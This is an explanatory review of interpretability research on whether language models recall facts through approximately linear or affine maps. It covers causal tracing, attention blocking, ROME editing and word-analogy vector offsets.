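# Linear semantic relations in language models: what factual recall experiments show

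## Facts, hidden states and the different meanings of "linear"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. After "Miles Davis plays the", a good model puts most of the probability on "trumpet". The network learned this fact from text during training and stores it somewhere in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can look it up like an entry in a database.

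Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, want to know how a language model gets from a musician's name to their instrument. One proposal, which has attracted a lot of work because it is so simple, is that for many kinds of fact the step from subject to answer is close to linear. Multiplying the vector that represents the subject by a fixed matrix and adding a fixed vector would give roughly the vector that represents the answer. The same matrix would work for Miles Davis, Jimi Hendrix and every other musician. If this is right, a simple formula describes part of a very complicated network, and researchers could use it to read facts out of a model or change them.

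"Linear" has at least four meanings in this literature, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Telling them apart requires a rough understanding of how a model gets from the prompt to the answer.

### From the prompt to the next word

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Suppose each of the four words in "Miles Davis plays the" is one token. The model looks up each token in a table and gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes the four vectors, one layer after another. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) ran experiments on in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

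Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings information to a token's position from the positions before it. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites anything: each computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. In the notation of *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024), the vector h at one position after layer l is

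h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l),

where a is the attention update and f the feed-forward update. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value after a given layer the hidden state. For the four-token prompt, Llama-3.1-8B produces 4 × 32 = 128 hidden states, not counting the vectors it starts from.

Information moves only from left to right. The hidden state at "Davis" depends only on "Miles Davis", so it is the same vector whether the prompt continues with "plays the" or "was born in", and the network can't tailor it to either question. The vector at "the" starts out as the table entry for that word, which contains nothing about Miles Davis, yet by the last layer it has to yield "trumpet". Attention must therefore bring in information from the name at some layer in between.

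Before predicting, the model normalises the last hidden state. Standard layer normalisation subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation and then applies a learned rescaling. Without the rescaling, (1, 3) and (10, 30) both become (−1, 1), so the overall size of the vector is lost. Most models also normalise the inputs to the attention and feed-forward parts of every layer. These steps are not linear, because doubling a vector before normalising it does not double the result, as it would if the vector were multiplied by a matrix. We therefore can't expect a linear map to describe the whole path exactly, and researchers look instead for an approximation that is accurate for the subjects people actually ask about.

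Last comes the unembedding, a matrix with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model takes the dot product of the normalised hidden state with each of these vectors, which gives every token a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole last step in one formula:

p(next token) = softmax(U · LN(h)),

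with U for the unembedding, LN for layer normalisation and h for the last hidden state. Softmax depends only on differences between scores. If "trumpet" scores 2 points more than "guitar", it comes out e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable, whatever the two scores are.

### Subject, relation, object

Artificial intelligence has a much older way of writing facts down, as triples of subject, relation and object: (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet). Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tied each end of the triple to a place in the network. The subject's vector s is the hidden state at the subject's last token, here "Davis", after some intermediate layer. The object's vector o is the last-layer hidden state at the end of the prompt, here at "the", from which the unembedding produces the object's first token. Between the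 two lies everything the network does in the layers after s. Write it as a function:

o = F(s, c),

where c is the rest of the text, including the words that express the relation. F contains attention, feed-forward parts and normalisation, many times over, and in general nothing about it is linear. What one can ask is narrower. Hold the relation fixed, let the subject vary over musicians, and see whether F then behaves like something simple.

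The choice of an intermediate layer matters because the table entry for "Davis", a common surname, can hardly encode that this Davis played the trumpet. According to the earlier work that Hernandez and colleagues build on, the early and middle layers add attributes such as his instrument and birthplace to the subject's hidden state, which researchers call enrichment. On this account, by about halfway through the network, s holds everything the model needs to answer a question about the subject. A linear map from s to o would then only have to pick out the relevant attribute.

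### Four claims

Here are the four claims that people make with the word "linear".

- A property has a direction. For "is French" there is a vector w such that the dot product w · s is high when the subject is French and low when it is not. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on hidden states, can find w.
- A relation is a translation: o = s + b, with the same vector b for every subject. The familiar word analogies of the "king is to queen as man is to woman" kind rest on this idea.
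- A relation is an affine map: o = Ws + b, with one matrix W and one vector b for the whole relation. Strictly speaking a linear map has no b, but the literature calls both kinds linear.
- The model computes the answer by such a map. When it completes the prompt, what it does between s and o amounts to multiplying by W and adding b.

The claim about directions is close to the linear representation hypothesis. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) describes this as the idea that models represent high-level concepts, such as whether a text is in French or English, as directions in the space of their internal vectors. The paper identifies three ways the hypothesis is interpreted: that word pairs differing in the concept all differ along the same direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector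 can change it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset, and the same is true of claims about relations.

A example with two-coordinate hidden states shows that an affine map need not be a translation. If W has the rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and b = (1, −1), the relation doubles the first coordinate and adds 1, and subtracts 1 from the second. A subject at (1, 2) goes to (3, 1), an offset of (2, −1), and a subject at (2, 1) goes to (5, 0), an offset of (3, −1). A translation would move both subjects by the same offset, so no single translation fits both, while the affine map fits both exactly.

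The best single translation is the average offset, (2.5, −1), which misses each object by half a unit. If the rule is to answer with the nearest object and these two are the only candidates, the translation still gets both answers right. The true offset is (x + 1, −1), where x is the subject's first coordinate, so it grows with x. For a subject at (10, 1), the object is at (21, 0), but the average offset puts it at (12.5, 0). Most experiments count right answers, which is a lenient test because a translation can name the right object for many subjects and still be the wrong description of the relation.

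An affine map in two dimensions has six free numbers, enough to send any three subjects that do not lie on one line to any three points. In 4,096 dimensions it has nearly 17 million, and can do the same for 4,097 subjects in general position. Hernandez and colleagues collected examples for 26 factual relations, with fewer than 400 per relation on average. A perfect fit to the subjects used to find the map would therefore not show that the relation is affine. The map also has to predict the right objects for other subjects.

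The claims also stand in a certain order. Every translation is an affine map, the one in which W leaves vectors unchanged. And an affine map brings probe directions with it. Write u for the unembedding vector of "trumpet" and leave normalisation aside. The score of "trumpet" is then

u · (Ws + b) = (Wᵀu) · s + u · b,

which is a linear probe on s with direction Wᵀu and constant u · b (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped). Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, prove the general version. If an affine map holds within some subspace, and the differences between the candidate answers' unembedding vectors lie in that subspace, then a linear probe on the subject's vector reproduces the model's probabilities over those candidates. The implication does not run backwards. A probe that detects "is French" has recovered one bit about the subject. An affine map for "was born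 in the city of" would have to produce a different vector for each of hundreds of cities, and nothing about the probe promises that.

### One matrix per relation

The idea of giving each relation its own matrix is older than the language models. Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, set out to complete triples of arbitrary symbols. Their method learned a vector for each concept and a matrix R for each relation, so that R times the vector a of the first concept would land near the vector b of the second. Minimising the distance between Ra and b does not work, since setting every vector to zero makes all the distances zero. They maximised a probability instead:

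exp(−‖Ra − b‖²) / Σ exp(−‖Ra − v‖²),

where the sum runs over the vectors v of all known concepts. The learning procedure gets credit only when Ra is closer to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

Their first test used the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as +3, with counting wrapping around after 9, so that 9 + 1 = 0. One can solve this by hand in two dimensions by placing the digits on a circle, 36 degrees apart, and treating +3 as a rotation by 108 degrees, which takes 4 (at 144 degrees) to 7 (at 252). The method found an equivalent solution with the digits in a different order around the circle. After training on 70 of the 90 possible triples, it completed all 90 correctly. No translation could do this, because adding 1 ten times leads back to the starting digit. Ten copies of the vector b would therefore have to sum to zero, so b itself would have to be zero.

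The second test used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people, 12 kinds of relative and 112 facts. The method used three-dimensional vectors and completed every triple, even with 12 of the facts held out of training. It correctly named both aunts of a boy called Colin when training had included neither fact. Earlier neural networks typically made one or two errors with only four facts held out.

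In a companion paper, *Learning Distributed Representations by Mapping Concepts and Relations into a Linear Space*, Paccanaro and Hinton report that most errors on family trees occurred because the system treated "brother of" as "son of the parents of", which makes every boy his own brother. *Learning hierarchical structures with Linear Relational Embedding*, which they published in 2001, addresses another weakness: a matrix gives an output for any vector, even when the relation has no answer. Christopher, at the top of the English tree, has no father in the data, but multiplying his vector by the "father" matrix still produces a vector, and some person's vector is the closest to it. Paccanaro and Hinton therefore added a "don't know" response that competes with the known people. An affine map on a language model's hidden states has the same defect, since it produces a top-scoring token for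 any input, even one the relation doesn't apply to, such as a comma.

Hernandez and colleagues borrowed the name linear relational embedding (LRE) from Paccanaro and Hinton and used it for affine maps that they estimate inside language models. Paccanaro and Hinton's method was designed to compute every answer by multiplying by a matrix, and it could arrange the vectors to make this work. A language model learns only to predict text, so if its hidden states allow such maps, that would be a discovery about the model. It would not by itself show that the model uses those maps to produce its answers.

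### Why a good fit can mislead

A change to the two-dimensional relation shows how the first three claims could all hold and the fourth fail. Suppose each subject's hidden state has a third coordinate, a serial number, so that the first subject is (1, 2, 1) and the second is (2, 1, 2). The later layers ignore the first two coordinates and look up the serial number in a stored table, where entry 1 is (3, 1) and entry 2 is (5, 0). The table covers a thousand subjects, all of which happen to obey the same affine rule. A researcher who fits an affine map from the first two coordinates to the output will predict every object perfectly, including those of subjects held back from the fit. A probe on the first coordinate will also work, and with a different table the relation could even be an exact translation. None of these results describes what the network does, because its output depends only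 on the serial number. If the first subject's state is changed to (2, 1, 1), keeping its serial number, the output stays at (3, 1), while the map predicts (5, 0).

Such a coincidence is plausible. A French-looking surname can leave a trace of "French" in a hidden state while the network gets the person's nationality from a memory of that particular name. The two agree for most people because surnames usually match nationalities.

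Hernandez and colleagues compute their maps from the model's own derivatives, which measure how the output changes when s changes slightly. In the rigged example those derivatives would be zero for the first two coordinates, so their method would avoid the error. They still warn that the encodings they find could be "correlative rather than causal", and they test this by editing s and checking whether the answer changes as the map predicts. Passing that test supports a modest version of the fourth claim, that the overall effect of s on o is roughly affine for the subjects tested. It would not show that any single component of the network contains W, because dozens of attention heads and feed-forward parts could together produce the same overall effect.

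Theory also gives a reason for caution, because two networks can compute identical next-token probabilities in different ways. Marconato and colleagues asked which linear properties all such networks must share. Under their definition, a relation is linear if, in the directions that matter for the answer, an affine map takes the final hidden state after the subject alone to the final hidden state after the subject and relation together. They proved that, under a condition on the subspaces involved, either every network with the same probabilities has this property or none does. Where the theorem applies, finding the map cannot show which computation a network runs, because a network that computes the same outputs differently would have the map too. By contrast, two offsets that are parallel in one network need not be parallel in another with the same probabilities, except within the subspace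 that affects the output. The theorem concerns final-layer vectors, whereas Hernandez and colleagues start from intermediate ones, so it does not settle what their maps mean.

A map can also reproduce a model's answers when those answers are wrong. Valer and colleagues asked Llama-3.1 to tell subjective statements from objective ones, which it did badly. A linear probe on the middle layers still approximately recovered the model's answers, including the wrong ones. So it matters whether a study scores a map against the model's answers or against the true objects. Valer and colleagues also point out that if a model gives the same probabilities whatever the subject, a probe with all its weights at zero and suitable constants reproduces them perfectly. Real relations come close to this when most of their subjects share one object. For those relations, a map should have to beat the score from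 always giving the most common answer.

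## Where a model recalls a fact: tracing and blocking experiments

Hernandez and colleagues read the subject's vector s at the last token of the name, after an intermediate layer. That choice comes from experiments in 2022 and early 2023, in which researchers damaged or repaired a model's computation in one place and observed the effect on the answer. They used GPT-2 XL (48 layers, 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters), both small by today's standards.

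### Restoring one hidden state

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced a method called causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They built a dataset of facts called CounterFact, took 1,000 prompts from it that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, and ran each prompt in three ways.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers store every hidden state. The correct object's token gets a probability of 27.0% on average.
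2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the vectors' own entries. The model can no longer tell who or what the subject is, and the probability falls to 8.47%.
3. In the restoration run, they corrupt the subject again, but at one token and one layer they overwrite the hidden state with the stored clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.

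If the probability recovers in the third run, the restored vector carries information that the later layers can turn into the answer. Repeating the third run for every token and layer shows where such vectors are.

Restoring a state had a strong effect in two places. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers. This was expected, because the model computes its prediction from there, and restoring the very last state brings back the original answer by construction. The other was the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The noise had lowered the probability of the original answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the single state at that token after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. An appendix instead gives the restored probability as 15.0%, a gain of 6.5 points. On either figure, restoring one vector out of several hundred recovers at least a third of the loss.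 The best layer varies from fact to fact. When Meng and colleagues picked the most effective layer for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%.

A hidden state is a running sum of attention and feed-forward updates, so the researchers next tested which updates had added the information. Restoring a single update had almost no effect, so they restored attention or feed-forward updates from ten consecutive layers at a time. At the last subject token, feed-forward updates recovered up to 6.6 points and attention updates 1.6. They then restored a clean hidden state while holding the feed-forward parts at that token to their corrupted outputs. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. We would expect this if the middle feed-forward parts look up facts about the subject and add them to the running sum. A clean state from before the lookup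 would then help only if the lookup still worked, while one from after it would already contain the facts.

The pattern held when Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, and it looked similar in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. It does not hold for every fact. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric. In such cases, any method that always reads the last token of the name will start from a poor vector, and a linear map computed from that vector may fail for reasons unrelated to linearity.

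### Blocking the route to the answer

Restoring a state shows that it is sufficient to partly recover the answer, but not that it is necessary. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that tests of sufficiency and necessity can give very different results, for instance when either of two routes through the model is enough to produce the answer.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, tested the need directly, by cutting connections. The attention part of a layer consists of several heads working in parallel. Leaving normalisation aside, each head adds to a position the vector

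α₁Mx₁ + α₂Mx₂ + … + αₙMxₙ,

where x₁ to xₙ are the hidden states at that position and all earlier ones, M is a fixed matrix belonging to the head, and the weights α are positive and sum to 1. The head computes the weights with a softmax over scores, one for each position. Setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero, so nothing can pass from that position through that head.

Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it answered correctly. They blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens, over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens, which express the relation, cut it by 35 to 45% in earlier layers. So the last position picks up the relation before the subject,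 even when the subject comes first in the prompt.

To see what the subject's state contains by then, the researchers applied the unembedding to it, as if it were the last hidden state, and looked at the 50 top-scoring tokens. For Iron Man, the tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then collected Wikipedia paragraphs about each subject and measured what share of the 50 tokens appeared there, leaving out common words. This share, called the attributes rate, climbed to nearly 50% at the subject's last token, well above the other positions they compared. The average of the subject's starting vectors scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL, so the layers must add most of the attributes. When the researchers set the feed-forward updates at that token to zero for ten early layers in a row, the rate fell by about 88%. Removing the attention updates instead lowered it by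 less than 30%.

Geva and colleagues last asked how the model picks one attribute from so many. They applied the unembedding to each attention update at the last position and checked whether the top token was the model's final answer. It was in at least one layer for 68.2% of GPT-2 XL's prompts, and this fell to 30.2% when they blocked attention to the subject. In the successful cases, when they applied the unembedding to the subject's own state, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens. Attention therefore does more than copy the subject's strongest attribute to the end of the prompt.

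Their account of recall has three stages. In enrichment, the early feed-forward parts add many attributes to the state at the subject's last token. In relation propagation, information about the relation moves to the prompt's last position. In attribute extraction, attention heads in the upper layers move the attribute that matches the relation to that position. This describes the typical case, but in nearly a third of the prompts no attention update had the answer as its top-ranked token. The blocking method is also limited, because information blocked in one layer may already have reached the last position in an earlier one. The researchers therefore blocked several layers at a time.

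### The lookup and the extraction up close

In *Fact Finding* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain completely how a model recalls one kind of fact, which sport an athlete plays. They studied Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They included an athlete only if the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

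Extraction was simple, and one attention head in layer 16 did most of it. The researchers multiplied this head's matrix by the unembedding vectors of the three sports to get a linear probe made entirely from the model's own weights, with no training. They applied the probe at the final token of the name, in place of everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, and it still identified the right sport for 98% of the athletes. Applied at earlier layers, it reached about 90% by layer 6, and it worked nearly as well when the model saw only the athlete's name and no question. For this relation, then, identifiable parts of the network carry out a nearly affine step from subject to object, though the output was a choice among only three sports.

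The team could not explain how the model does the earlier lookup step. Attention in the first two layers brings the parts of the name together at its last token, and feed-forward layers 2 to 6 turn them into a vector from which a probe can read the sport. The team tested two explanations of how the neurons in those five layers do this, and the evidence went against both. The first was that individual neurons respond to a combination such as "Michael" with "Jordan" and write the sport directly. But the input to the neurons that wrote the sport already depended on the combination, so earlier neurons had to be involved. The second was that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary vector of its own, and the later ones store a sport for each vector. If so, a probe should not get better at reading the sport during those first few layers, but its accuracy rose steadily through them.

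After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up. They suspected there might be no structure to find, because nothing about the name Tim Duncan implies basketball and the network has to memorise the link. Their data could not settle the question, since five layers of about 10,000 neurons each could store 1,500 facts in a great many ways. The claim about linear relations concerns only what happens after the lookup, so it does not depend on knowing how the network stores the facts.

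Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, looked more closely at extraction, again mainly in Pythia 2.8B but for a range of relations. Their method relies on the residual stream being a sum. If one treats the final normalisation as a mere rescaling, the score of "Italy" is the total of what every head and feed-forward part contributes to it, and a head's contribution splits further into a part from each token it attends to. For prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of", they found four kinds of contribution:

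- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of its attributes, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries, including "Italy" and "Spain", whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads do both.
- Feed-forward parts at the last position also raise many countries at once.

None of these reliably gives the answer alone, but "Italy" is the one token they all raise. Chughtai and colleagues compare this to testing whether a number is divisible by 6. The number gets one point if it is even and one point if it is divisible by 3, then loses 1.5. So 12 scores 0.5, while 8 and 9 both score −0.5. Only multiples of 6 end up above zero, even though no step checks for 6. The model's method is crude, since a subject head still raises "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.

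This differs from the three-stage account, in which the last position uses the relation to fetch one attribute. Here much of the selection happens by adding contributions together, and some heads contribute attributes other than the one requested. This also suggests why an affine map might work. In o = Ws + b, the subject heads would supply much of Ws, and the relation heads and feed-forward parts, whose contributions hardly depend on the subject, would supply much of b. The correspondence is loose, because the attention weights can change with the subject and preliminary results indicated that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. The dataset was small and written by hand.

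### Newer models

Later studies mostly find the same places but disagree somewhat about which parts of the model matter most there. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports an early site at the subject's tokens and a later one at the end of the prompt in every language model it tested, with both attention and feed-forward parts active at each site. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, early attention matters more than the feed-forward parts at the subject's last token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced four models, including some that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. Feed-forward parts dominated the early site in all four, and early attention was only a secondary effect in Qwen. The last two studies disagree about which parts matter most in Qwen,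 but both point to the subject's last token.

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether a linear probe can identify the relation just before the model writes the object. They used three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a sentence with the subject and object blanked out, and the model then had to fill in the blanks, so the whole context was available before it wrote the object. The probe had to choose among five relations after training on five examples of each, so guessing would be right 20% of the time.

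When the probe could use each attention head's contribution separately, it was right 90 to 91% of the time. With the attention part's full state, where the heads' contributions are no longer separate, it was right 75 to 87% of the time. With only what the heads had brought over from the subject's last token, it was right 60 to 74% of the time, depending on how the researchers processed the contributions. The last position evidently gets much of its information about the relation from elsewhere in the prompt, as expected from the account by Geva and colleagues. The probe still did far better than chance using only the information from the subject's token. One plausible reason is that the type of subject narrows down the relation, since a sentence about a star is more likely to be about its constellation than about its mother.

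When the probe was tested on all 16 relations at once, its scores varied widely by relation. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". Scores tended to be lower for relations with many possible objects and for relations whose subjects and objects are often connected in other ways. Popovič and Färber treat these as correlations that could have several causes. Their probe identifies the relation, not the object, so a high score does not mean that a linear map would find the object.

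### Does successful editing confirm the location?

Meng and colleagues had a second argument for their location: they could change a fact there. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second matrix W of a feed-forward part as a memory. For the subject's last token, the layer computes a vector k, the key, and W turns it into an output Wk. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, one first searches for an output v that makes the later layers answer "Paris", and then replaces W with

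W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ / (uᵀk), where u = C⁻¹k

and C is a matrix of statistics about keys in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as desired. For another subject's key x, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times uᵀx / uᵀk, and the choice of u keeps that ratio small for typical keys.

On 7,500 CounterFact records, the edited GPT-2 XL preferred the new object almost every time, and did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects, whose objects should not have changed, it preferred the true object in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before editing. The edits generalised best at the subject's last token and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there.

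That match was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing a given layer should work better for the facts that tracing places there. But at layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer to edit accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing layer 6 still changed them.

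Hase and colleagues got similar results with other measures of success and with editing methods that succeed less uniformly than ROME, whose average score of 99% at layer 6 might leave little variation to predict. They also varied the task, for example by erasing a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped predict success most when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite a noised subject, a task nearly the same as the tracing experiment, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

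Researchers who replied largely accept the finding but differ over what it means. Hase and colleagues themselves suggest that tracing and editing answer different questions. Because layers add to the same running sum, a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers have contributed. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) propose that changing a hidden state along some direction can activate a normally dormant pathway, so the output changes as intended even though the model doesn't ordinarily use that pathway for the fact. They link this to edits like ROME's.

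*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends a role for localisation. Its experiments compared several ways of choosing which weights to change, and edits to the components that look up a fact were more robust than edits to those that extract it. On this view, Hase and colleagues' result counts against causal tracing as a guide to editing, but not against every method of localisation. Wang and Veitch (2025), by contrast, conclude in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that successful editing gives little or no evidence about where a behaviour is encoded. In an example where the evidence for a location had looked strong, they searched for the best possible edit at randomly chosen locations and found that it could work as well as retraining the whole model.

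ROME is therefore weak evidence for where a fact is stored. This matters less for the choice of s, because reading a vector at the subject's last token requires that the vector contains the information and that later layers use it, not that the layer's weights store the fact. The restoration and blocking experiments are direct evidence for both conditions.

### What the location leaves open

Those experiments provide very little evidence about the function F that maps s to o. Causal tracing copies the entire clean vector, so it would restore the answer whether the later layers multiply that vector by a fixed matrix or compare it with a long table of stored names. Blocking attention removes the vector's entire contribution, so either kind of function would fail.

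Apart from normalisation, an attention head's output is linear in the states it reads if the weights α are held fixed, which gives some reason to expect a linear step. But the weights may differ between subjects such as Miles Davis and Jimi Hendrix, and dozens of later layers can change the result. Enrichment may matter more than any of this. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a linear map succeeds to the extent that the subject's state already represents the answer prominently.

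## A relation as one added vector

The simplest candidate for the function F is a translation, o = s + b, which adds the same vector b to every subject vector s. The idea comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word the same vector in every sentence.

### Word analogies

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, found that each relation had a characteristic offset between the word vectors of a neural language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gave a vector very close to the one for "queen". This method gave the correct answer to almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions.

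Another paper from 2013 introduced a cheaper way to train such vectors and a larger test. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained each word's vector to predict the words around it. Their test had 8,869 questions about meaning and the world (Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?) and 10,675 about grammar (great is to greater as tough is to what?). To complete "a is to a* as b is to …", one computes

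x = a* − a + b

and picks the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with x, which means the smallest angle to it. The best vectors, with 1,000 numbers each, got 65.6% of the questions exactly right. Random guessing would score almost nothing.

The search excluded the three words in the question. When *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (Linzen, 2016) allowed them as answers, the nearest word to x was b itself ("king" in king − man + woman) in 93% of cases. *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) made the same change with a widely used set of vectors trained on Google News, and accuracy fell from 74% to 21%. The paper also reran a famous example of gender bias, "he is to doctor as she is to …". The standard program answers "nurse", but it cannot answer "doctor" because that word is in the question. It answers "doctor"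 when the restriction is removed.

A person solving an analogy would also rule out the question words, but excluding them lets a method succeed without any consistent offset, as long as the right answer is b's closest neighbour. Linzen tried answering with that neighbour and ignoring a and a*. This got 70% of the plurals right, and even adding the offset in the wrong direction got 45%. Over all 14 categories, the neighbour scored about 24%, against 60% for the full method, so the offset did contribute something. Linzen also reversed the questions. If a relation were an exact translation, subtracting the offset would work equally well in reverse, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%.

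Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, worked out where the score comes from. Write p = a* − a and q = b* − b for the two offsets, where b* is the right answer. Apart from a factor for the vectors' lengths, the score of b* is

(b + p) · b* = b · b* + p · q + p · b.

Only p · q compares the offsets. Across 40 relations, the largest term was b · b*, which measures how similar the two words themselves are. The offset term was always positive but nearly always smaller. A positive value proves little, because if countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, the offset from France to Beijing will point in roughly the same direction as the one from France to Paris. Fournier and colleagues therefore compared the offsets of true pairs with those of shuffled pairs. In several popular sets of word vectors, the offsets of true pairs were closer to parallel.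 The regularity is real but much weaker than the original scores suggest.

A relation's vector can form even if the training text never mentions the paired words together. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) reports that analogies survive when the relation's own word pairs, such as king with queen, are removed from the training text. The paper's mathematical model of word co-occurrence reproduces this result.

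### Adding a vector inside a language model

A language model's hidden states depend on context and pass through many nonlinear steps, so offsets may no longer work there. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) looked for them in models from the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to BLOOM (176 billion). Each prompt gave one solved example and then a question. The three main tasks were to name the capitals of 248 countries and territories, to capitalise a colour word, and to put 1,567 verbs into the past tense.

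The researchers applied the unembedding to the hidden state at the prompt's last position after every layer. When they asked GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. Averaged over many prompts, most of the models made the same switch about two thirds of the way through their layers, and it looked sharper in larger models. In the Poland example, layer 19's feed-forward update caused the switch. Adding it to a state that decoded to "Poland" gave one that decoded to "Warsaw".

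If this update is a translation, it should also map China to Beijing. Merullo and colleagues saved the vector from a single prompt of this kind and tested it on texts like "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". A model continues this text with "China", and nothing in the text relates to capitals. As GPT-2 Medium processed the text, they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector. The right capital became the top token in 21.3% of cases. The figure was 53.5% for capitalisation and 7.8% for the past tense.

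Those success rates are modest, but the correct answers rose in the rankings even when they did not reach first place. Capital cities went from about 10th place to 3rd. The capitals of American states went from about 17th to 4th, although the vector came from a question about a country. Irregular verbs improved about as much as regular ones. Subtracting the capitalising vector turned capital letters into lower case, as reversing a geometric translation should. For 37% of countries the vector had no real effect, which Merullo and colleagues attribute to weak memory of less-mentioned countries.

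Replacing the output of a single layer raised the right answer's rank but did not bring it to the top, so the translation seems to build up over several layers. In GPT-J, the method worked well for capitalisation but had only weak effects on the other two tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the layers by hand for GPT-2 Medium, and a different choice might suit GPT-J better.

The vector is also added to a different state than the s of Hernandez and colleagues, which is an enriched state at the subject's last token. Here the state is at the end of the prompt and decodes to the subject's bare name. This also differs from the three-stage account, in which attention brings the finished attribute to the end of the prompt. Merullo and colleagues speculate that when enrichment has not supplied the answer, attention copies the bare name and the feed-forward layers then convert it into the answer.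 They leave open how the two mechanisms interact.

If the prompt states that the capital of Poland is Warsaw before asking for it, "Warsaw" appears at layer 16 of GPT-2 Medium with no "Poland" stage before it. Attention can copy the answer directly, so there is nothing for an added vector to convert. Merullo and colleagues tested this difference between copying and conversion by removing feed-forward parts, starting from the last layer. The colour task allows a close comparison because the model only has to copy "brown" if the solved example has a lower-case answer, but has to produce "Brown" if that answer is capitalised. With 24 feed-forward parts removed, BLOOM's accuracy fell by 17% on the copying version and by 73%, to almost nothing, on the other. The feed-forward parts are therefore necessary for the conversion, but removing them cannot show that they add a constant vector.

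Merullo and colleagues conclude that the model uses this mechanism only for one-to-one relations. For nationality and official language, which GPT-2 Medium answered correctly more than 70% of the time, the subject's name never became the top-ranked token before the answer did. But they did not try transplanting a vector for these relations, and the pattern was also mostly absent for noun plurals, even though those are one-to-one.

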